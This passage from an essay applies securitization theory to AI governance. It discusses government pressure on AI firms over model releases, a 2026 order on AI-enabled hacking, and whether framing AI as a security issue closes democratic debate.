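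Securitization theory requires an audience to be persuaded, but it is hard to tell persuasion from pressure when companies negotiate in private. OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Its agreement was legally voluntary, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI accepted the government's view of the danger.

*High vs. Low AGI* suggests that people accept security claims more easily when they have no direct experience that contradicts them. That could help explain why people accepted warnings about AI-enabled hacking, since few have watched a model find an unknown software flaw. But even fewer have experienced a catastrophic loss of control, and American officials were much less willing to act on warnings about it.

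A simpler explanation for the timing of the 2026 order is that AI became better at hacking. Trump signed it within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. The Copenhagen School deliberately sets aside whether a danger is real, so it can't weigh this explanation against its own. Its concepts are more useful for explaining why governments acted on only some dangers. Better hacking skills don't explain why the order omits biological weapons and loss of control, or why Britain dropped bias from its agenda, which depended on choices by politicians and agencies.

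### Is it bad for democracy?

Wæver objects to securitization mainly because it lets those in power close a debate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* similarly argues that AI policy choices with several legitimate answers become questions of national survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a risk to manage over the long term, with public standards and room for compromise. They admit that this approach can also do harm by making insecurity seem permanent and encouraging people to police themselves.

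Sears viewed security more favourably, if its purpose was the survival of humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether his approach would safeguard humanity or "globalise power". A world body that could stop dangerous AI projects would need to inspect data centres everywhere, and the people running it could abuse that authority. But if the danger is as great as Sears feared, ordinary bargaining may be too slow, and a country that restrains itself alone may achieve little.

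Events since 2023 only partly support the fear that security language ends debate. In Britain, a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5 helped prompt a House of Lords debate. In the United States, members of Congress were considering three major proposals on frontier AI by December 2026, after a year of alarming cyber incidents. People can use security claims to demand laws and public scrutiny as well as to avoid them.

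Secrecy, as in the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models, has done more damage than the word "security". Vuori defends the theory's original focus on speech, arguing that it keeps people responsible for the security claims they make. Journalists and opposition politicians could question Kyle about what he said in Munich, but they had much less information when Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect.
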